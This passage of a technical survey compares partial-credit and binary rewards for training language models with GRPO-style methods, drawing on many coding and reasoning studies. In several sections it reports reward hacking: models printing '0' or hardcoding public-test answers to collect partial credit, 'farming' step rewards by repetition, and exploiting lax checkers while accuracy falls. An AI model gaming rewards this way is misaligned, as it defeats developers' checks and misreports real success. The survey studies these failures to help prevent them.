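Without any weighting, ODRPO scored 47.8 on the larger model. The improvements are small, and reward dropped suddenly about 60% of the way through the larger model's GRPO run, which may account for some of the gap. None of the training used a checker with a definite right answer, so the results provide little evidence about partial credit in mathematics or programming.

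Patel and colleagues also prove that GRPO has no single objective when scores have three or more levels. With a binary reward and large groups, GRPO's updates raise a fixed function of the success rate p, (2/π) × arcsin(√p). With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and groups of two, no function has a gradient that matches GRPO's average update, though the discrepancy shrinks as groups get larger. Without such a function, the effect of a series of updates can depend on the path the policy takes. ODRPO restores an objective by adding up one arcsine term for each level. It is no longer guaranteed to have an objective with the median weighting, or with the final rescaling across the batch that Patel and colleagues used in their experiments.

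### Keeping only the ranks

GOPO spaces advantages evenly from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst, which removes the influence of extreme scores. In the example with an inconsistent judge, changing the first response's score from 6 to 1 would put it last but could not move the second response above either response that scored 7.

Ranking doesn't solve the other problems. The best of several failures still gets 2, the same as a full success would. The formula also assumes that no two scores are equal, which is reasonable for a neural network that returns many decimal places but not for a checker with only a few possible scores. If three identical failures received different ranks, the trainer would reinforce one and discourage another for no reason.

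Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarisation and conversation, using scores from a reward model. GPT-5 then chose between the two methods' responses at matching points in training. For an eight-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of the comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on conversation. On summaries, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation score in about half as many steps as GRPO.

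Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight rollouts, the average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO and about 1.71 in GOPO, so typical advantages are about 31% larger in GOPO. Choi and colleagues found that GOPO also moved the model away from its starting point faster. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would help separate the effect of ranking from that of larger updates.

### Adding random noise to the score

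Partial credit gives different scores to different failures, and those differences carry information about quality. Wei and colleagues tested something close to varying the scores without adding that information. Their method, ReDit, adds a small random number to each score. In most experiments, they drew the number either from a uniform distribution between −0.05 and 0.05 or from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, about 0.029.

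Accuracy improved on all three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in geometry with diagrams:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.91% | 89.07% | 90.76% |
| MATH | 39% | 48.01% | 52.55% |
| Geometry3K | 40.43% | 43.10% | 44.67% |

With noise added to the rewards, 1,000 training steps matched or exceeded what plain GRPO achieved in 9,000. Noise also raised DAPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.52% to 89.34%. The original rewards weren't strictly binary, because they included points for features such as format as well as correctness.

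One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all score 0, and noise changes their scores to 0.03, −0.02, −0.01 and 0. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives advantages of 1.60, −1.07, −0.53 and 0, so the first rollout is reinforced almost as strongly as if it were the only success in the group. If the last rollout had scored 1, the same noise would have barely changed the advantages. Noise therefore matters mainly in groups with uniform scores, where it pushes the policy in random directions that cancel out on average.

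Two of Wei and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. Because the division rescales the noise, reducing the noise's range from 0.05 to 0.01 should make little difference in a uniform group, yet the smaller noise gave only a limited improvement. Noise also added 1.56 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to omit the division. Without the division, advantages in a uniform group would be only about 0.03.

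Wei and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a theorem that gives a minimum training time, which falls as the variance of the rewards rises. The noise adds about 0.0008 to the variance. At a 1% success rate, a binary reward has a variance of 0.0099, so the minimum falls by only about 3%. That can't account for a ninefold reduction in training steps, and a lower minimum doesn't guarantee faster training.

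In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the rule-based reward with a reward model's continuous score. Adding noise then made no noticeable difference. This suggests that the benefit of noise depends on having few distinct scores, but it doesn't show why.

If the gains are real, a graded reward could outperform a binary one by a few points even if its levels carried no useful information about quality. This is most plausible when the model already succeeds often, as on GSM8K, and less plausible when successes are very rare. Noise unrelated to the response adds nothing to the average gradient, whereas half credit in the earlier two-part task made the average gradient on the first part 50 times larger.

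A more direct test would shuffle the partial scores among the failed rollouts in each group. GRPO would calculate the same set of advantages for the group, but a higher score among the failed rollouts would no longer indicate a better attempt. If a model trained on the shuffled scores improved as much as one trained on the originals, the improvement would not have come from the information in the partial credit.

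## When partial credit holds a model at partial success

Partial credit can slow training even when it ranks failures correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a response with a middling score can draw probability away from the best response and keep the policy near the middling one for a very long time. In the case they analyse, crediting the middling response doesn't change which policy is best, only how long training takes to find it.

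### Probability times advantage

Their setting has one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. The policy gives each response a number called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The trainer knows every response's score and probability, so it computes the exact gradient instead of estimating it from rollouts, and it takes very small steps. In the simplest version, reinforcing one response doesn't directly change any other response's logit. Each logit then follows a simple rule:

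growth rate of a response's logit = its probability × its advantage

The advantage is a response's score minus the policy's current average score. The rule multiplies this advantage by the response's probability, so an excellent response that the policy rarely writes becomes only slightly more likely. Sampling error does not cause this, since the gradient is exact.

Suppose a model starts with a 0.01 probability of giving the best response, which scores 1, a 0.2 probability of giving a middling one, which scores 0.8, and a 0.79 probability of giving a wrong one, which scores −1. The average score is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. If the middling response scores −1 instead, the average is −0.98.

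| Response | Starting probability | Advantage (middling scores 0.8) | Logit growth | Advantage (middling scores −1) | Logit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.016 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| Middling | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.284 | −0.02 | −0.004 |
| Wrong | 0.79 | −0.38 | −0.300 | −0.02 | −0.016 |

When the middling response scores 0.8, its advantage is slightly smaller than the best response's, but it is 20 times as probable, so its logit grows about 17 times as fast. When it scores −1, only the best response's logit grows.

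A response's probability depends on how its logit moves relative to the others. A language model can usually fail in thousands of ways, so suppose the 0.79 is spread thinly over many wrong responses. The best response's probability then starts by falling at about 4% per unit of training time, while the middling response's rises at about 23%. If the middling response scores −1, the best response's probability rises from the start, at about 2%. (If the whole 0.79 belongs to a single wrong response, the best and middling responses both gain probability at first, but the middling one gains more than twice as fast.)

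The early loss takes a long time to reverse. Once the wrong responses have almost disappeared, the policy writes the best response with probability p and the middling one otherwise, and p grows at a rate of 0.4p²(1 − p)². It takes about 270 units of training time for p to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 2,500 if it starts at 0.1%.

Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible responses and the same three scores. The middling response started with a probability of 50%, and the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%. In each case the policy first concentrated on the middling response and stagnated. The delay was longest when the best response was rarest at the start. When the middling response scored −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. Both patterns also appeared when the trainer estimated the gradient from samples.

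### What the theorem proves

According to the theorem, giving a response a middling score instead of the lowest can delay success by any length of time if the best response starts out rare enough. Success means an average score close to the maximum.

The theorem applies only when the middling score is positive and all the wrong responses share a single score of zero or less. It also restricts the starting probabilities. If the best response scores 1, the middling one 0.8 and the wrong ones −1, the wrong responses must start with between 4% and 8% of the probability and the best response with less than about one in a million, so the middling response must start with 92% or more. The example above and the simulations show the same mechanism, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

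The proof divides training into two stages. In the first, the middling response's logit grows so much faster than the best response's that the best response keeps losing probability until the middling one is almost certain. In the second, the policy has to shift probability back to the best response, but the gradient almost vanishes because nearly every response it samples gets the same score. If the best response starts with probability ε, the training time needed to reach a near-maximal average score is at least a constant times ε^(−14/13). If the middling response instead gets the lowest score, the time needed is at most a constant times 1/ε.

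The difference between these two times grows without limit as ε shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly. Making the best response 8,192 times rarer only doubles the ratio the theorem guarantees. These are bounds, so the real slowdown may be larger, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it is dramatic in relative terms.

A corollary applies the result to partial credit, where the middling response is a failure of no value to the designer. The policy can stall on this response in the same way, even though a full success always scores higher.

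The stall resembles the problem of uniform groups, which partial credit is supposed to solve. Shang and colleagues point out that scores vary more at the start of training when middling responses earn partial credit. The variation collapses later, once the policy writes little else and nearly every rollout earns the same partial score. Partial credit can therefore make groups less uniform early in training but more uniform later.

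GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The theorem leaves this step out, but it should make it easier for a model to escape partial success. In a group of 96 rollouts, a single full success gets an advantage of about 9.7 whether the other 95 scored 0 or 0.5, though the model still has to sample that success first.

### When the middling response resembles the best one

In a neural network, reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each response a list of numbers, called its features, and computing its logit from those features and the policy's weights. Raising one response's logit then raises the logits of responses with similar features and lowers the logits of responses whose features point in opposing directions.

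If the middling and best responses oppose each other, the delay is longer than in the basic theorem. From some starting points the policy never reaches the best response, even though some weights would make that response almost certain. If the two responses are similar enough, partial credit does no harm, because raising the probability of the middling response also raises the probability of the best one. If they are extremely similar, withholding partial credit can do harm, because lowering the probability of the middling response also lowers that of the best one, and the policy may never learn to write the best response reliably.

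The earlier task with two independent parts, A and B, is an example of helpful similarity. A policy that gets A right more often also gets both parts right more often. With half credit for each part, the gradient on B doesn't depend on A, so learning A first can't trap the policy. The calculation for that task favoured partial credit, while the theorem gives a reason to avoid it, because they rest on opposite assumptions about how much a partial success helps with a full one.

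By this reasoning, partial credit is safer for a program with one bug, which shares nearly all its text with the corrected version, than for a brute-force program that needs a different algorithm. This is an extrapolation, since Shang and colleagues tested the effect of similarity only in small simulations.

### Two constraints in one response

Shang and colleagues also looked for the stall in real language models. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests to chatbots, and added the same pair of constraints to every prompt. The constraints came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line.

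The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 96 responses per prompt. The graded reward gave 0.5 for each constraint a response met. The binary reward gave 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise.

When the model started noticeably better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the model started about equally good at each, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found the same patterns with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, using other pairs of constraints.

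The binary reward was unreliable, however. Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable. When responses that meet both constraints are rare, learning depends on whether enough of them turn up during training. A developer who chose the binary reward in this experiment would have risked getting a model that met neither constraint, when partial credit would have secured one.

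Two other pairs were exceptions to this pattern. One required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required the model to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. In both pairs, the model was much better at one constraint from the start, yet it learned both quickly with partial credit. With the binary reward, it learned both constraints in only one of the two pairs. The binary reward often failed when the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

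A large gap between the starting probabilities is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't enough to predict which reward will work. The experiment also can't show how often partial credit causes a stall, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported those whose behaviour they considered representative.

One compromise is to use partial credit only until full successes appear. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun, Cao and others on a model that almost never succeeded. The model did better when training began with partial credit and then switched to a binary reward than when the reward was binary throughout.

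Another approach redesigns the partial credit. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards each segment of a response for its progress towards the solution, such as proving a lemma that later steps can use. Training directly on these rewards can favour the wrong policy, so the method gives a response full credit for any intermediate point it has made obsolete by getting further. The graded and binary rewards then have the same best policies, provided some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. A shared best policy doesn't rule out a stall, however, since the two rewards in Shang and colleagues' theorem also share one.

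### Collecting the cheap part

A model can stall while making real attempts that fall short. It can also learn to earn partial credit without attempting the task, which is a form of *reward hacking*. The scoring encourages this when almost any response can earn one component of the score, and that component is worth more than a real attempt earns on average.

Suppose a checker gives a program 1 if it passes every test, 0.2 if it runs without error but gives wrong output, and 0 if it crashes. When the model tries to solve the problem, 5% of its programs pass, 35% run but give wrong output, and the rest crash, so the average reward is 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12. A program that ignores the problem and prints "0" runs without error every time and gets 0.2, so training favours it. With a binary reward, the model's attempts to solve the problem would average 0.05 and the program that prints "0" would get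 0.

Honest attempts would earn more reward than the shortcut if they averaged more than 0.2. But a model that has largely stopped making them gets little practice, so it may not reach that point.

*Agnostics* measured what this exact bonus did to a four-billion-parameter model that was learning to program in Lua. The researchers trained two models with the 0.2 bonus and compared them with one trained on a binary reward. The scores count only programs that passed every test:

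| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With 0.2 bonus, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 bonus, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

On the Codeforces problems, which came from the same source as the training problems, the bonus lowered the model's score by 9 to 11 percentage points. The gap on LiveCodeBench is less certain because two other binary runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%, which overlaps with the results for the bonus. The untrained model scored 11%, so the models with the bonus still learned a good deal of Lua.

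During training, the average credit from the bonus rose faster than the credit from full successes. Besides printing fixed strings, the models often described their programs as "draft" answers. The researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples in the prompt, but the models tended to write the expected answers directly into the program. The researchers then dropped partial credit altogether.

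When reasoning steps earn credit, a model can take a different shortcut and repeat a step that scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on such rewards often try to "farm" them by restating early steps, much as the simulated bicycle collected its reward by riding in circles. In one of its experiments, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 117. The reward was 1 for that answer and 0.6 for 118, which results from one specific oversight at the end. For any other answer, the reward was a judge's score for the reasoning. The judge also had to flag circular reasoning, which lowered the reward by 0.3 unless the final answer was correct.

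The penalty depends on the judge detecting the repetition, and it addresses only that shortcut. The medical model OpenAI trained used other shortcuts, packing its answers with synonyms and treatment plans to earn points for wording.

### DeepCoder's case for a binary reward

Some developers rule out partial credit in advance. In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model on about 24,000 problems. They chose not to give a program a reward of K/N for passing K of N tests, because the model might learn to print the answers to public tests or settle for programs that pass only simple edge cases.

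A model can earn partial credit by gaming the score. If a problem has 15 tests and the model can recognise three of them, a program that prints those three answers gets 0.2 from a K/N reward and 0 from a binary one. A model can also earn partial credit with a real attempt to solve the problem, such as a program that handles empty lists and single numbers but has no working method for anything larger. This second case is closer to the stall that Shang and colleagues describe.

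Luo and colleagues give a reward of 1 to code that passes every sampled test and 0 to code that fails any of them or is in the wrong format. Some problems have hundreds of tests, so they run only the 15 with the longest inputs, which they treat as the hardest. This makes simple edge cases less likely to dominate the score, and it would do the same for a K/N reward.

After training, the model solved 60.6% of recent LiveCodeBench problems, up from 53.0%. This shows that a binary reward can work well for a model that already succeeds often. Luo and colleagues cite risks of K/N credit but report no comparison with it, so the result doesn't show that K/N credit would have done worse.

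### Binary checkers can be gamed too

Luo and colleagues also found that problems with few tests encourage a model to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers, so they removed every problem with fewer than five tests. A binary reward does not prevent this behaviour. If a problem has only three tests, a program that prints the three right answers scores 1, the same as a program that solves the problem.

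*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a binary checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. It cites work by Helff and others on tasks in which the model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with a binary reward often listed the label of each example instead of inferring the rule. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the labels were correct.

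When a checker accepts some wrong responses, the average reward can rise while the model gets worse. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward rises but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues observed a language model whose reward from the checker rose as its correctness fell.

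Wrong responses that the checker accepts can also reinforce themselves. They contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the update tends to push the model towards them more strongly as they become more common.

A model can game partial credit even when the checker makes no mistakes, whereas gaming a binary reward requires a flaw that lets a wrong response pass as a full success. The Lua programs that printed "0" did run without errors, so they correctly earned the 0.2 bonus. More thorough tests would protect a binary reward, but these programs would still earn the bonus.

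On the other hand, gamed partial credit is easier to detect than a binary checker's acceptance of wrong responses. The checker records full successes separately, so a developer can see partial scores rising while full successes lag behind, as happened with the Lua models. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from the training record whether a binary checker is accepting wrong responses, since the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. To find out, the developer needs information from outside the checker, such as an audit of a sample of the accepted responses.

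## Programming: passing every test or a share of them

Running a program's tests once gives both a binary score and a pass rate, so researchers can train two copies of a model identically except for which score serves as the reward. Li and colleagues did this with three models and found no lasting benefit from the pass rate. The teams that report gains from partial credit weighted the tests differently, used the pass rate for only part of training, or scored something other than tests.

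### Two rewards in otherwise identical runs

Two of the three models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, write out long reasoning before they answer, while the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not. Li and colleagues trained them on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, two collections of programming puzzles and contest problems, and tested them on 403 later ones. Each run took 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and so went through the training set about 14 times. All other settings stayed the same.

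| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The two rewards gave nearly the same pass@1 in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead in the other. On pass@16, the binary reward led in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Two points is about eight of the 403 problems, and there is one result per combination, so no single row is strong evidence. But partial credit should help most with problems that a model rarely solves, and any such benefit would appear in pass@16.

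With GRPO, the 7B model improved faster early in training when rewarded for the pass rate than when given a binary reward, but the binary run then caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial scores while full successes are scarce.

They also compared which training problems the 7B model could solve after each GRPO run, counting a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. The two runs agreed on 97% of problems. Much of that agreement comes from the 2,650 problems both runs solved, so the failures are more informative. The pass-rate run solved 45 of the 819 problems that the binary run failed, and the binary run solved 52 of the 826 that the pass-rate run failed, so partial credit didn't make a separate group of hard problems solvable.

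Two variations on the pass-rate reward didn't change the overall result. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Training on the pass rate for the first 256 steps and on the binary reward after that gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as using the binary reward throughout.

### A denser signal with little direction

Li and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for the result, that programs tended to pass either all of a problem's tests or none, which would make the pass rate nearly binary. Among groups whose scores weren't all equal, 77.5% had at least three distinct scores, and 47.2% of the programs in them scored strictly between 0 and 1.

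They then tested whether this richer signal pushed the model towards correct programs:

1. They took an early version of the 7B model from the pass-rate run and found problems on which all 16 of its programs failed. They kept the 392 problems for which DeepSeek-R1 could write a correct program.
2. For each problem, they computed GRPO advantages from the pass rates and made one small update to the weights.
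3. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability of DeepSeek-R1's correct program.

A binary reward would have changed nothing. A pass-rate reward did little better, and most of the changes were very close to zero. When the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group and gave it a score of 1, its probability rose clearly under both rewards.

That last comparison favors full successes, since the added program was a paraphrase of the one whose probability was measured. A model might also get closer to its own solution without making DeepSeek-R1's more likely, and many tiny updates could add up. So the probe doesn't prove that partial credit is useless in these groups, but it does suggest why the final results were so similar, since an update near zero is close to what the binary reward gives.

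Li and colleagues repeated the test with one rollout at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some rollouts made the correct program more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely cancelled. This partly explains why the updates were small.

DeepSeek-R1's labels for the failed programs suggest a cause. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one patchable program had a negative one. For example, the update reinforced the brute-force grid program that passed 84% of its tests and discouraged a program that was closer to the right method.

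The 57.4% figure is the highest in the range. DeepSeek-R1 could see each program's pass rate when labeling it, and hiding the pass rate lowered the figure to 41.9%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figure was between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the instructions. Even a fairly good score would produce some conflicts, because one program of each kind among 16 is enough to create one. The share of problems on which the best-scoring wrong approach beat the best-scoring patchable program varied less, from 29% to 37% across all the judges and instructions.

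### Many easy tests and a few hard ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Binary* that the plain pass rate could do worse than a binary reward, but they attribute this to the mix of tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 contest problems with an average of 104 tests each. They counted a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs already passed it. In the collection these problems came from, about half of the problems had more than 90% easy tests. A program can therefore beat its group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without passing more of the tests that most programs fail.

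One example has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Scoring rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| More weight for harder tests | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The second rule gives each test a weight of e^(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of the model's programs that pass it. A hard test then counts about 4.5 times as much as an easy one, but there are ten times as many easy tests, so A still scores higher. VeRPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also divides each weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. The 100 easy tests together then count about as much as a single easy test would, so B scores higher.

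This correction stops easy tests from dominating, but it doesn't measure how many repairs a program needs. Program B fails half of the easy tests, and its approach could be as wrong as A's.

VeRPO adds the advantage from this weighted score to a separate advantage for passing every test. In the main experiment, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each failure. The figures are pass@1:

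| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| VeRPO's weighted score alone | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| VeRPO with its partial credit removed | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Pass rate plus VeRPO's outcome reward | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07% | 40.44% |

The plain pass rate did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, which agrees with Li and colleagues. Full VeRPO beat the binary reward by 8.83 points on Codeforces, but not all of that gain came from partial credit. Without partial credit, VeRPO still scored about three points more than ordinary GRPO. This difference may be due to the remaining reward, which is worth more when the model needs fewer attempts, or to chance variation between runs.

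Partial credit therefore accounts for about 5.8 points on Codeforces and 2.4 on LiveCodeBench. The plain pass rate would have added only 1.1 of those points on Codeforces and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, so most of the Codeforces benefit came from reweighting the tests. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, lowered VeRPO's Codeforces score from 40.44% to 38.05%.

Even this comparison tests more than a graded score for a whole response, because each of the four attempts got its own partial score. A good second attempt could therefore score higher than a bad third one. When the model had only one attempt, as in the study by Li and colleagues, VeRPO's average lead over the binary reward was 1.26 points.

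*MiMo* (2025), the technical report on a seven-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, describes an earlier way to stop easy tests from dominating. The method is based on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks. Several models attempt each problem, and the developers group its tests by how often those models pass them. Under the "soft" scheme, each group has a fixed number of points, divided equally among its tests. Under the "strict" scheme, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and all easier ones.

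Suppose a problem has six easy tests, three medium ones and one hard one, and each group is worth a third of the score. A program that fails only one medium test has a pass rate of 0.9. It scores 0.89 under the soft scheme but 0.33 under the strict one, where it loses all the points for the medium and hard groups. The strict scheme guards against rewarding programs that pass a hard test by luck, but it can give a nearly correct program a low score.

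*MiMo* plots both schemes against a baseline but gives no figures for the difference. The finished model solved 57.8% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, but its training also included mathematics and several changes to GRPO, so that score is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

The version of difficulty weighting that Li and colleagues tried was an approximation, because some details of the original aren't public. They ranked each problem's tests by difficulty and divided them into thirds. If 90 of 100 tests are easy, the "hard" third can include more than 20 tests that most programs pass. Their result is therefore weak evidence against *MiMo*'s scheme, and they didn't test VeRPO's weights. (*RefineRL*'s squared score also favours programs that get further through the tests, but it depends on the order in which the tests run.)

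### Partial credit before the first success

Partial credit has had its clearest success on a task the model had never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of puzzles from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

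Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 puzzles from this family in three ways:

| Training reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Pass rate levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no full successes |
| Pass rate first, then binary | Under 1% full success for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The experiments differed only in the data, the starting model and the reward, so this comparison isolates the reward. Neither reward worked alone. The pass rate got the model to write partly correct programs, but progress then stalled, much as Shang and colleagues' theorem on middling responses would suggest. The binary reward could replace the pass rate only once some programs had begun to pass every test. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce one success about every 13 steps.

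A warm-up of 100 steps with the pass rate as the reward also helped in another family of puzzles, which the model could solve occasionally from the start. It made later training with the binary reward faster and steadier. In a third, harder family, the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

The model could also reach its first success without partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained it on simpler puzzles, then on a family about matching patterns, and it went on to master the original family with a binary reward. When the middle stage instead used puzzles about comparing numbers, which were about as hard, the model made little progress. Easier problems work only if they teach something the target problem needs, and a developer may not have such problems. Rewarding the pass rate requires only the tests that the target problem already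 has.

### Similarity to a developer's fix

*SWE-RL* compares a reward for textual similarity with one for exact match, which is a less direct test because neither reward runs any code. The researchers trained two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same settings, one on each reward. Both rewards gave −1 for a badly formatted answer.

The models were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and were given the files that needed editing. The model trained on similarity fixed 34.8% of the issues, up from 5.4% before training. Part of that gain came from learning the format, since the untrained model produced a correctly formatted edit only 12.2% of the time. The model trained on exact matches learned the format about as well but fixed fewer issues.

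This comparison also changes only the reward, but its binary reward requires an exact match, which is a far stricter standard than passing every test. The result favours partial credit over a checker that rejects most correct answers. It can't show how a similarity score compares with a binary reward from tests, which would accept any working fix.

A better measure of similarity may help when running tests takes too much time or compute. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a language model to judge whether two fixes had the same meaning. This gave better results than comparing their text, and even the model's low scores were informative.

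### Agents that work for many steps

An agent that repairs software reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of steps before a checker scores its work. Failed attempts at such long tasks often get a good deal right. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of agents on research tasks, attempts that scored 0 under a binary rule still passed 52% to 66% of the individual checks on average. A binary score ignores this partial success, but the result doesn't show that rewarding it in training would help, especially if most of the checks are easy.

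*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that training with a binary reward eventually collapsed. The agent often failed to submit its work, either because it kept rechecking its changes or because it wrote tests so strict that its own code couldn't pass them. It earned nothing for this partial progress, and the average reward fell. The developers then forced the agent to submit whatever it had and adjusted the reward according to why the attempt had ended. They didn't give credit for a share of the tests, so their results are better evidence for fixing the submission problem than for rewarding pass rates.

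In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) give partial credit for a different skill, writing tests. Their agent writes both a repair and a test for it. A correct repair earns 3 points. The test earns between −0.5 and 1.5 points, mostly for the share of known wrong repairs that it catches, and good working habits earn up to 0.6. An attempt with a correct repair therefore scores at least 2.5 in total, which is more than the 2.1 maximum for an attempt with an incorrect one.

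This cap keeps successes above failures, but when every repair in a group is wrong, GRPO can still reinforce the one that comes with the best test. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the cap doesn't determine the sign of every advantage. They give extra credit to individual test lines that catch wrong repairs, but this doesn't change the repair's own advantage.

After this training, the agent solved 43.0% of 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt, up from 35.2% after an earlier stage of imitation. Training on correctness alone produced only about a third as much improvement in telling right repairs from wrong ones, so the extra credit seems to have taught the agent to write better tests. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, the agent's partial scores rose steadily, but it never fully solved a task.

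Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, credit individual steps. After each edit, a copy of the project runs the tests, and the trainer computes a potential:

potential = share of target tests fixed − 0.1 if any working test has broken − 0.5 × share of working tests broken

Each edit earns 0.2 times the change in potential it causes, and earlier steps get a smaller share of that credit. An edit that makes one of four target tests pass earns 0.05. If the next edit breaks 2% of the working tests, the potential falls by 0.11 and that edit loses 0.022. The agent also gets a little credit for opening the relevant files. The trainer adds these credits to a binary RLOO advantage, which lies between −1 and 1, so the outcome of the whole attempt usually matters more than any one step.

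The idea comes from the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, and it stops an agent from earning credit by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code. But the potential doesn't return to zero at the end of an attempt, so a failed attempt keeps its credit and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements on repairing issues and on writing whole projects. Because the credit goes to particular steps, those improvements are evidence for process rewards more than for graded scores on whole attempts.

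The details of a failed test can also help without becoming part of the reward. In *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), every attempt gets a binary score. When an attempt fails during training, the agent starts again from the original code, with the failed repair and the test output in its prompt. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt, compared with 38.9% for ordinary GRPO and 27.9% before training. A version trained with the second attempt but not the test output solved 40.4%, so some of the gain came from the extra practice. When allowed two attempts, the model trained with the test output solved 52.8%, and the version trained without it solved 47.9%.

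An error message can show the model which case failed and why, whereas a pass rate of 0.9 only gives the trainer the share of tests that passed. Liufu and colleagues' method is an alternative to pass rates, but they didn't compare it with partial credit, so their work isn't evidence against pass rates.

### Why the findings differ

The studies differ most in how often the model could already succeed. By the end of its binary run, Li and colleagues' 7B model could solve 77% of its training problems at least once, so it had full successes to learn from on most problems. The *Manufactoria* model began with no successes. In the earlier calculation for a two-part task, partial credit loses its advantage once successes are common.

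A rare success also helps more when the training problems resemble one another. All 742 *Manufactoria* puzzles in the main experiment involve finding a sequence of colours, so a method that solves one can solve many others. Contest problems often need different algorithms, so a partly or fully correct program for a graph problem may teach the model little about an arithmetic problem.

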